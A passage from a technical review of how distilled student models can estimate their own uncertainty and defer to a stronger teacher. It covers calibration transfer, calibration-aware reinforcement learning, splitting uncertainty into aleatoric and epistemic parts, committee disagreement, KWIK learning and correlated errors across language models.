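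Averaging doesn't correct the teacher's overconfidence. On the algebra problems, the teacher's confidence was about 30 points too high, and its ordinary student's was still 21 points too high. The probe's confidence was nearly right on average, and its student's was only 6 points too high. This suggests that developers can sometimes get a better-calibrated teacher from a model's activations than from its answers. However, random guessing would score 20% on these problems, so neither student had learned much. Brown and Russell also compared only averages, which can't reveal discrimination.

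Averages can also hide poor calibration. Medina and colleagues tested one student on the larger ImageNet collection whose mean confidence was also about 6 points above its accuracy, but its calibration error was 0.194, compared with 0.152 for its teacher. Accuracy had improved in distillation while calibration got worse. They did not measure discrimination either.

Other researchers correct the teacher before distillation. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, divided a teacher's raw scores by 1.5, which spreads out its probabilities without changing its top answers. The part of the calibration error that comes from overconfidence fell from 9.3 to 1.2 points in one teacher and from 16.9 to 8.5 in its student. In a second pair, it fell from 11.2 to 2.4 in the teacher and from 11.1 to 2.9 in the student. Both students also became slightly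 more accurate. Again, the results don't show whether the students got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

Dividing every score by the same number treats easy and hard inputs alike. In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead retrain the teacher to make less confident predictions on inputs that are hard for it. When its top answer is wrong, they also move some of that answer's probability to the correct one. With their settings, if a teacher gave 70% to a wrong answer and 20% to the right one, the student would be trained on 35% for the wrong answer and 55% for the right one. The smaller of their two students averaged 92.5% accuracy on five text-classification datasets, compared with 91.6% for the best alternative, and they also report better calibration. The method needs correct labels, so it would be hard to apply where the amplified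 system's answers are the best available.

A student in iterated amplification resembles the image classifiers more than the language models in that it usually trains on finished answers and replies in a single call. Unless it has memorised its training data, its probability for an answer should approach how often the amplified system gave that answer to similar-looking questions. These probabilities would therefore be a better basis for deferral than any confidence copied from the amplified system, although they would predict agreement with that system rather than truth.

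Students that act over many steps are less likely to inherit a sound sense of their limits. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that small errors in imitation accumulate and lead the student into situations its teacher rarely met. A confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will also be too optimistic wherever the teacher could have recovered and the student can't. The survey describes the transfer of calibration to smaller agents as "largely untested".

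### Training a student to doubt

Developers can train a student to be less confident when it is likely to be wrong, rather than rely on it inheriting this from its teacher. *Gatekeeper* (2025) does this for the small model in a cascade. Its loss raises the model's probability for answers it already gets right and flattens its probabilities where it is wrong. On a four-option question that the model gets wrong, training pushes the probability of each option towards 25%.

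This method mainly trains discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It doesn't necessarily make answers given with 80% confidence right 80% of the time. The tuned cascades did better than cascades using ordinary confidence, though most comparisons were with a single untuned baseline. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes the method's reliability on corrupted inputs as an open question.

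Gatekeeper's improvement has a drawback, because the small model partly unlearns how to handle complex questions in order to concentrate on easier ones. In an ordinary cascade, this may be worthwhile, since the larger model takes the complex questions anyway. In iterated amplification, it could weaken the amplified system, as could other ways of specialising the student.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add calibration to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that earn the most reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. In their method, RLCR, the model also states a confidence *q*, and the reward becomes

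$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model's expected reward is highest when the confidence it reports, *q*, equals *p*. That maximum is *p*², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability. A student that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average by reporting 60%, but only 0.24 by reporting 95%.

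A logarithmic penalty for bad calibration lacks this property. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, even if the model correctly states 50% confidence. The model could get zero instead by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. The squared penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They compared the model trained with RLCR to one trained only for correctness, whose confidence estimates came from several sources.

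| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctness only: stated confidence** | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| **Correctness only: token probabilities** | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| **Correctness only: separate classifier** | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| **RLCR: stated confidence** | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

RLCR's stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the separate classifier's and much better calibrated than the other model's stated confidence or token probabilities. It also separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the other model's stated confidence did, but that model's token probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC. Those probabilities were much too high on average, probably because the model had settled on an answer in its written reasoning before it reached the answer tokens. A developer with access to them and some labelled examples could still choose a suitable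 threshold and defer about as effectively, without retraining the student.

RLCR has an advantage over a target based on the student's average success because it scores each attempt by its own result. A model can therefore get a higher reward by detecting that a particular attempt has gone wrong.

Studies disagree about whether this training reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues measured a drop of less than a percentage point on these questions, and they prove that the best possible behaviour under their reward involves no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger drop when they compared RLCR with GRPO, a standard method that rewards only correctness. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chemistry was 65.8% with RLCR and 74.5% with GRPO, and on tool use it was 61.9% and 65.7%. Olmo's accuracy was 6.3 points lower with RLCR on chemistry and 7.8 points lower on tool use. RLCR had the lower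 calibration error in all four comparisons, but its ranking scores were only slightly higher in three and were lower in the fourth.

These results don't contradict the proof, which doesn't cover how close a limited training run will get to the best possible behaviour. The models and tasks also differed, and Zhang and colleagues may have had less reason to tune RLCR carefully because it was competing with their own method. Still, a loss of 4 to 9 points in every comparison is hard to dismiss. Even if the student recognised all its extra errors and sent those inputs back, each one would require another call to the amplified system.

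## Telling doubt a stronger model could resolve from doubt it could not

A student with perfectly calibrated confidence can still waste calls to its teacher on questions the teacher can't resolve. Suppose the student assigns a 50% chance to a fair coin landing heads and a 50% chance to a long column of figures adding up to more than a million. A confidence threshold treats the two questions alike. But an amplified system would use up its calls on the coin and still end at 50%, while it could settle the other question by adding up the column.

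Researchers call doubt about the coin aleatoric and doubt about the column epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may have a best estimate of 20% but be unsure of it for lack of data.

### Splitting the entropy

The usual measure of total doubt is Shannon entropy:

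$$H(p) = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$$

It is one bit for a 50/50 prediction and zero for a certain one. To split it, one puts the same question to several models and compares the entropy of their average prediction with the average of their separate entropies:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The average entropy within the *M* models counts as aleatoric. The remainder, *I*, is the mutual information and counts as epistemic. It measures how much doubt about the answer would disappear, on average, if one learned which model was right. The table shows this calculation for three pairs of models answering a yes/no question.

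| Chance of "yes" from each model | 50% and 50% | 10% and 90% | 0% and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average prediction** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Total entropy (bits)** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average entropy within models** | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| **Mutual information** | 0 | 0.53 | 1 |

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two extremes with an X-ray of an injured bone. If a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast, the scan itself may be ambiguous, or the model may be unable to choose between two diagnoses, one that definitely calls for a cast and one that definitely doesn't.

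The formula can only detect doubt that makes the models disagree. If two models both give 50% for the column of figures because neither can add it up, the mutual information is zero and the formula counts all the doubt as aleatoric, even though a calculator would remove it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls this shared part of the error "invisible".

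### The doubt this teacher can remove

Even a perfect split wouldn't tell a student when to defer, because some epistemic doubt is beyond its teacher too. What matters is the difference between the student's expected loss and the teacher's on the same input:

$$L(p, s) - L(p, t)$$

Here *p* stands for the true probabilities, *s* for the student's prediction and *t* for the teacher's. This is the earlier comparison of the two systems' chances of being right, with losses instead of error rates. In the table below, the loss is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer. The student gives each answer 50% on all four yes/no questions, so its loss is always one bit.

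| Question | Teacher's probability for the correct answer | Teacher's loss (bits) | Doubt removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A coin toss** | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| **A column of figures** | 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| **A fact that no copy of the student has learned** | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| **A puzzle that misleads the teacher** | 10% | 3.32 | −2.32 |

Doubt about the obscure fact is epistemic, since the fact is knowable, but this teacher can't remove it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes doubt that can be removed with more data of the same kind from doubt that requires a different source of data, where a single sample may be enough. A reference book could settle the obscure fact, even though a thousand more calls to the student could not. Bouchard's cascades had a similar problem when later models also failed on the questions the first model had trouble with.

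*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison into a rule for choosing whether to answer, route or abstain. In the main version, the stronger system is an oracle that gives the true probabilities, so its remaining loss is irreducible. Answering incurs the student's whole expected loss, routing incurs the irreducible part plus an added penalty, and abstaining incurs a fixed penalty.

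Suppose the fee for routing is 0.10, the penalty for abstaining is 0.25, and the student expects a loss of 0.35 on each of two questions. On the first, the oracle would remove 0.30 of this loss, so routing has a total loss of 0.15, the lowest of the three options. On the second, the oracle would remove only 0.05, so routing has a total loss of 0.40. This is worse than answering, at 0.35, and the system should abstain, at 0.25.

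### Using a larger model's certainty as a label

Applying such a rule requires predicting, without running the teacher, how much doubt the teacher would remove. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, trained probes to do something close to this for single tokens. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has really only one possible continuation, while "Vänern is" could continue in many ways. The researchers ran a small and a large model over the same text. They labelled the small model's doubt epistemic where the large model was almost certain, and aleatoric where both were unsure.

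The small model was LLaMA 7B, and the text came from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. Because the two models' entropies rise and fall together, the researchers used only tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, about the uncertainty of a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. They also balanced the two classes and matched them on the preceding token. The probes' task was to predict the label from the small model's activations.

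| AUROC | Larger model: 30B | Larger model: 65B |
|---|---|---|
| **Best threshold on the small model's entropy** | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| **Linear probe, Wikipedia** | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| **Same probe, question-and-answer forums** | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| **Same probe, code** | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| **Same probe, European Parliament proceedings** | 0.79 | 0.81 |

These results are striking for a linear probe trained only on Wikipedia, but the researchers had excluded tokens on which the large model was moderately unsure. When they put these back and split the classes at 1 bit, accuracy with the 65B model fell from about 85% to about 75%. On ordinary text, where the classes are far from balanced, the probes tended to be right when they flagged a token but missed many they should have flagged.

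A second method, which needs no larger model, shows the small model one of its own candidate tokens as if another document had used it, then repeats the original prompt. If the model lacks a fact, it should copy the token. If many continuations would be good, it should mostly ignore the token. The method gave AUROCs of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B but only 0.53 to 0.54 for the Pythia family, barely better than chance.

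The researchers admit that their aleatoric class is a catch-all, because it includes facts that neither model has learned. This is useful for deferral, since handing such a token to the larger model would not help. It would be a bigger problem if the larger model were confidently wrong, because the label is based only on its confidence. Memorised text causes a similar error, because a large model can be confident about wording that nobody could have predicted.

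 Memorised text causes a similar error, as a large model can be certain of wording that nobody could have predicted.

In a more recent comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the small model's reducible loss from its distance to a larger reference model, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the smaller Qwen models. Among the larger public models they tested, disagreement between models predicted this loss better than entropy or a probe like the one above, though a probe takes much less compute to run than a second model.

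### Learning from pairs of answers

Another approach is to collect more than one answer to each question. Suppose a model gives each X-ray in a large group a 50% chance of being labeled "cast". If one doctor labels each scan, half the labels will be "cast" whether all the scans are ambiguous or half clearly show a cast and half clearly don't. If two doctors label each scan independently, they will disagree on half the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

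*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) gives a version of the split that uses variance in place of entropy:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The left side is the total doubt about a group of inputs that receive the same prediction, and the right side splits it into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Two independent labels for the same input disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the aleatoric part is half the rate of disagreement. If a calibrated student assigns 50% to each of 1,000 questions and the two labels disagree on 100 of them, the total is 0.25, the aleatoric part is 0.05 and the epistemic part is 0.20.

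Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues point out that distillation suits this method because developers can ask the teacher the same question repeatedly. Each extra answer from an amplified system takes many calls, so developers might collect repeat answers for only a sample of questions. The pairs show only how much the teacher's answers vary, so a teacher that makes the same mistake twice will look as if it could settle the question.

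Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict two independent answers to each question, letting it see the first while it predicts the second. Someone who already knows the material gains nothing from peeking at a neighbour's answer, so how much the model's prediction changes indicates how much it had left to learn.

Take a fair coin, and a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails. The model gives heads 50% in both cases. After seeing one toss land heads, it should stay at 50% for the fair coin but go to 100% for the trick coin. If *p* is its first probability for an answer and *p*′ its probability after seeing that same answer, the estimated squared error of *p* is

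$$p\,(p' - p)$$

The estimate is zero for the fair coin and 0.25 for the trick coin, whose real chance of heads is 50 percentage points away from the model's prediction. Johnson and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average whenever the model's predictions about pairs are calibrated.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which has labels from more than 50 people for each of 10,000 small photographs. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. In a harder version, they added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with its actual squared error.

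| | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ensemble of eight networks** | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| **Best model trained on pairs** | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version while its estimate stayed the same. Its members were presumably missing the same things.

A second test used a small language model trained to make true statements about the digits of pi, such as "That's an even number". Each statement has a low probability because there are many to choose from. Asked about the 2,506th digit, which it hadn't learned, the model produced "Sure, that's six". When it was shown that sentence as a first answer, the probability it gave the sentence roughly quadrupled, which showed that it had been guessing. The measure occasionally failed, mostly on malformed sentences, where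 it could give absurdly large values.

The third test resembles a student imitating a better-informed teacher. Experts crossed a frozen lake knowing which patch was unsafe, but the model could see the patch only half the time. Ordinary imitation would have taught it to cross at random when it couldn't see the patch. Instead, it was trained on pairs of expert routes with the patch in the same place for both, which let it reject any route whose probability would rise sharply if it saw an expert take it. Although it had never seen an unsafe route in training, the model went around the lake when the patch was hidden and crossed when the patch was visible. This is a promising remedy for the copied certainty described earlier, but a small simulated lake is very different from an amplified system.

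### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to splitting entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Suppose a learner knows nothing about a coin's bias and considers every chance of heads from 0% to 100% equally likely. The mutual information, which is the epistemic part, is 0.28 bits. It is 1 bit for a learner who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails and considers both equally likely. It seems odd that the learner who knows more should have more epistemic uncertainty.

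This ordering makes sense for deferral, though. A teacher given the exact bias of the first coin would still have an average of 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the next toss, whereas one given the exact bias of the second coin would have none.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the aleatoric estimate is an average over the learner's own beliefs, so if those beliefs are wrong, the estimate is wrong too, by an unknown amount. The two models that couldn't add up the column are an example. Repeated labels partly answer this objection, because they are evidence from outside the model. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted mixtures of probabilities match the real ones, it gets the aleatoric part right on average across all the inputs that receive the same prediction. But this can't be checked without repeated labels, and some outcomes, such as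 a patient's recovery, happen only once.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two concepts. "Aleatoric" has meant the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, and the doubt that would remain after unlimited training, and these three quantities can differ. Mutual information only estimates how much doubt unlimited data would remove, and the estimate can be far off.

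One proposal starts from a decision and the loss it could incur. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, and the reducible part is the amount by which new information is expected to lower that loss. For a deferring student, the new information is the teacher's answer, so the reducible part is the teacher's advantage. That advantage still has to be estimated, but this doesn't require deciding whether the original doubt was aleatoric.

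It is also unclear how often the split improves deferral in practice. Peale and colleagues grouped inputs by the student's top answer and its confidence, then estimated both parts of the loss from repeated labels. On artificial data, their rule clearly beat deferring by total uncertainty. On CIFAR-10H and two sets of sentence pairs that people often label differently, it did little better than total uncertainty once the student was calibrated, because inputs with more of one part of the loss usually had more of the other.

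A model trained to predict the reducible loss directly sometimes did better than the researchers' method, but it got worse when they changed the loss function. Their method only needed new numbers in the final step. It could also abstain, which lowered the total cost on one of the sentence-pair datasets. Developers with a single teacher and a loss function that won't change may therefore have little use for separating the two kinds of doubt, except to check whether the teacher shares many of their student's doubts.

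### Ambiguous questions

Suppose a parent asks what dose of a medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. A stronger model wouldn't have the weight either, so the doubt looks aleatoric from the input alone. But the parent probably knows the weight, and asking for it could remove the doubt.

Confidence is a poor guide to these cases. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that uncertainty scores rise when a question has several valid answers, as "Name a river in France" does, even if the model could list dozens. When the question itself is ambiguous, the scores are lower than for questions the model gets wrong, because the model picks one reading and answers confidently. A student that uses a confidence threshold could therefore hand over the river question, which it can answer, but answer an ambiguous question about a dose itself.

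Differences among a model's answers to the same question can help identify ambiguous questions. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses ten answers per question to attribute the model's uncertainty to ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. To check these attributions, the researchers clarified the questions and measured the uncertainty again. Where the uncertainty had been attributed to ambiguity, it fell by 37% for Llama3-8B, from 1.869 to 1.176.

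Sampling this many answers is slow, and *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) calls for a faster way to measure ambiguity in medical questions because users need a prompt reply. A trained detector would be faster. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that a signal of ambiguity helps predict errors, but the method needed training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

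*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) argues that for language agents, distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic doubt matters less than finding ways to reduce doubt, including asking users or using tools. That seems right for a student model that can do either. Calling a stronger model may still help if it is better at noticing what the user left out. But if an amplified system doesn't notice that a question about a child's dose omits the child's weight, its copies may each assume a different weight, and it could combine their sub-answers into a dose that is right for none of those weights.

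## Disagreement among several models as a signal

Developers can train several students instead of relying on one student's confidence. The system returns the answer when the students agree and defers to the stronger system when they don't. This works even with models that return only text.

Suppose three student models each get 10% of a set of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, all three will agree on the right answer 73% of the time, and on the same wrong answer about once in 9,000 questions. Deferring the other 27%, where they disagree, removes nearly all their errors. But if the three models make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, so they never defer and keep the full 10% error rate. Real committees fall between these two cases.

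### From query by committee to cascades

The idea of using disagreement as a signal comes from research on choosing which examples to label. In *Query by committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed training a committee of students on the same data and then requesting the label they disagreed about most. They analysed a toy problem called the high-low game, where the students locate a hidden number using labels that mark other numbers as above or below it. If the labels so far place it between 0.4 and 0.6, every student that fits them gives the same answers outside that range, so only a label inside it adds information. Each such label cuts the range by a similar fraction on average, so the error falls exponentially with the number of queries.

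A version closer to deferral filters a random stream of inputs through a committee of two models and requests labels only for the informative inputs. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, showed that the error still falls exponentially if the expected information from each query stays above a fixed minimum.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017, applying the committee approach to modern neural networks. Developers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and average the predictions. The members tend to disagree where the training data did not determine the answer, and the mutual information in the previous section measures this disagreement.

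Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, used agreement among off-the-shelf models to decide when to defer. Several small models answer each input. If the share voting for the most common answer exceeds a threshold, the cascade returns that answer. Otherwise, it passes the input to a tier of larger models. The threshold is set using a small number of held-out examples, and the method requires no training.

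The obvious drawback is having to run several models on every input. If the cascade has *k* small models, each costing a fraction γ of what the large model costs, its average cost as a share of the large model's is

$$k^{1-\rho}\,\gamma + \text{deferral rate}$$

where ρ is 0 if the small models run one after another and 1 if running them together costs no more than running one. With three models at a fiftieth of the large model's price, ρ = 0 and a deferral rate of 20%, the cascade costs 6% + 20%, or 26%. With models at a fifth of the price, it costs 80%, and most of the saving is gone. (Running them side by side helps with waiting time, but the computation still has to be paid for.)

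An amplified system that makes thousands of calls uses so much compute that running three student models before it would add almost nothing to the total. The extra compute needed to train three students could matter more.

The savings from Kolawole and colleagues' cascade depended heavily on the setting. At 2024 prices, it cost between 1/2 and 1/25 as much per request as earlier cascades of language models reached through APIs, with similar accuracy. On rented hardware, it cut costs by at least two-thirds for image tasks but by only 10–30% for language tasks. Accuracy usually rose by 1 or 2 points for a given amount of computation, though that comparison assumed the ideal case of ρ = 1.

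Voting doesn't work for summaries or translations, because two good ones rarely match word for word. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, instead score each model's output by its average similarity to the others. The cascade returns the highest-scoring output if its score is high enough. The table compares a 70-billion-parameter model used alone with cascades limited to 40% of its computation.

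| Task (measure) | Agreement cascade | Token-probability cascade | 70B model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions about a given text (accuracy)** | 84.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| **News summaries (ROUGE-L)** | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| **French to English (BLEURT)** | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| **Trivia from memory (accuracy)** | 75.0% | 77.6% | 80.7% |

The cascade matched or beat the large model on two tasks and came close on summaries. It did worst on trivia, where small models have to recall answers that aren't in the prompt. On the other tasks, it did only slightly better than deferring based on token probabilities, so a developer who has the student's weights may not gain much in quality from a committee.

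Asking several different models seems better than asking one model several times. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) took 12 answers to each problem from one model and compared two ways of choosing among them. On 674 olympiad mathematics problems, the model's most common answer was right 65.4% of the time. Choosing the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different companies, each solving the problem once, raised this to 72.6%. One model tends to repeat its own mistakes, which different models are less likely to share.

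### The theory of asking when hypotheses disagree

These cascades have no guarantee about how often the models will agree on something false. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a much stricter standard, called KWIK learning. A KWIK learner may answer "I don't know" and be told the correct output, but the chance that it ever gives an inaccurate answer must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "don't knows" must also stay below a limit. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, so future inputs don't need to resemble past ones.

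The simplest such learner keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the evidence so far. It answers when all of them agree, and asks when any two differ. Each question rules out at least one hypothesis, so with |*H*| hypotheses and noise-free answers it asks at most

$$|H| - 1$$

times. Li and colleagues' example is a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner therefore needs at most 89 "don't knows" to predict what will happen with any of the 1,024 possible groups.

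The guarantee depends on one of the hypotheses being true, an assumption called realisability. Suppose the bar has two instigators, Ann and Bob, but every hypothesis allows for only one. Ann comes in alone, the hypotheses disagree, the learner asks, and there is a fight. Every remaining hypothesis now has Ann as the only instigator. When Bob comes in alone, they all agree that the evening will be quiet, so the learner wrongly predicts a quiet evening without asking.

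A learner that must never be wrong may also need to ask a very large number of questions. For rules of the form "yes if all of these conditions hold", chosen from *n* conditions, a learner that can guess makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) questions, which is about a million for 40 conditions. Noise also increases the number. The standard method needs 738 tosses to learn one coin's bias to within 5 percentage points with 95% certainty.

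*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) discusses KWIK as one approach to a safety problem it calls inductive ambiguity identification. The problem is how to make an AI recognize when its training data leave the right answer open, and ask a person. The paper illustrates this with an old parable about a network that appeared to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had only learned that the Soviet photographs were taken on sunny days. If a KWIK learner had one hypothesis based on tank type and another based on brightness, the two would disagree on a sunny picture of an American tank, and the learner would ask a person.

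A committee of five neural networks trained on the same photographs would probably not disagree about a sunny American tank. Training tends to find the simplest rule that fits, so all five may learn brightness. Their different random starting weights then produce five versions of one hypothesis, whereas a KWIK learner has to keep every hypothesis that fits. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets or linear rules with few dimensions. A variant that doesn't assume the true rule is in the class can need exponentially many labels even for linear rules.

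Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the idea to an agent that imitates a demonstrator, which makes it the closest theoretical match to a student that defers to its teacher. The imitator never finishes training, and its world never resets after a mistake. It works as follows:

1. The imitator starts with a list of possible demonstrators, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the real demonstrator act.
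2. It ranks them by weight, and takes one seriously if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
3. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these leading models gives.
4. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The imitator spends the remainder on asking the demonstrator to act.

If one leading model gives "brake" a probability of 70% and "steer" 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator brakes with probability 60%, steers with probability 30% and asks for help with probability 10%. If one model gives "brake" 95% and "steer" 5%, and the other gives the reverse, the imitator asks for help 90% of the time. The imitator never takes an action by itself if any leading model gives that action zero probability.

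The bound on queries is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^3 \;\le\; |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where θ is the probability of asking at step *t*, |*A*| is the number of possible actions and *w* is the prior weight of the true demonstrator. Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking has to shrink towards zero, although the total number of queries may still be infinite. A second theorem puts the chance that the true demonstrator always stays among the leading models at 1 − α/*w* or better. A small α makes the imitator safer and raises the bound on queries steeply.

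When both conditions hold, events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the world reacts the same way to both. This guarantee only makes the imitator about as safe as the demonstrator, so it doesn't correct the demonstrator's mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million possible demonstrators and α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, roughly 4% of the occasions when a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. With equal prior weights, the theorem's bound for this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful for estimating how often such a system would ask.

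The researchers list the realisability assumption among the main weaknesses of their results and concede that it is often unrealistic. It is especially hard to satisfy in iterated amplification. A list of all computer programs would include the amplified system, but nobody can search that list. The more practical version contains only programs that run in linear time, which excludes a tree of calls that grows exponentially. If the hypotheses are student models small enough to run with little compute, the teacher is almost by definition not among them, which is part of why distillation is imperfect.

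### Mistakes that models share

Language models agree on wrong answers far more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that committees may become less informative as their members improve.

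*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had picked among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, with all 37 models choosing the same wrong answer on some questions.

Shared mistakes hurt voting more than they hurt deferral. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and the paper concludes that consensus doesn't make answers more reliable. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so at least one disagreed with the majority on about nine-tenths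 of the questions the vote got wrong. A rule that deferred on any disagreement would have sent those questions to the stronger system, though it might have sent many others too.

Liu gives a formula for the errors that no such rule can catch, where all *M* models give the same wrong answer:

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{r}-1$$

Here *a* is the models' average accuracy, *r* is the correlation between their errors, and *s* is the chance that a model that errs gives the most common wrong answer. The product is the probability that all *M* models are wrong at once, and *s* to the power *M* is the probability that, if they are all wrong, they all give that same answer.

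For three models that are each right 80% of the time:

| Correlation of errors (*r*) | Chance of the tempting answer (*s*) | All three wrong | All three wrong and in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.6 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| **0.5** | 0.6 | 8.8% | 1.9% |
| **0.8** | 0.9 | 15.3% | 11.2% |

In the last row, the committee misses more than half of each model's errors. Liu's own panel of four was unanimously wrong on none of 60 competition mathematics problems, 3.0% of a set of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of a broad ten-option exam. A wrong answer in mathematics can be almost any number, so models that err are less likely to agree on the same one.

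Shared errors do the most harm among confident answers, because a cascade keeps those answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined this with Jev, a cheap commercial classifier that grades writing against set criteria and returns only probabilities. The paper compared Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections graded on a scale with the verdicts of three language models. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were unrelated. The result for a second classifier, from a different company, was somewhat better, at 86.5% against an expected 47.9%.

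Across all of Jev's errors, the other models repeated the error most often in Jev's top confidence band, where the rate was 81–93% depending on the collection and exceeded chance by the widest margin. A developer who sought a second opinion from these models on Jev's confident verdicts would therefore have learned very little. No cascade from Jev to these models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test data, though many cut costs by more than half.

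Some of these errors may be defensible. Where several people had graded the same writing, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the graders disagreed about. Disagreement among graders can't explain the whole pattern, though, because repeats also occurred on items where the graders were unanimous.

### Students of the same teacher

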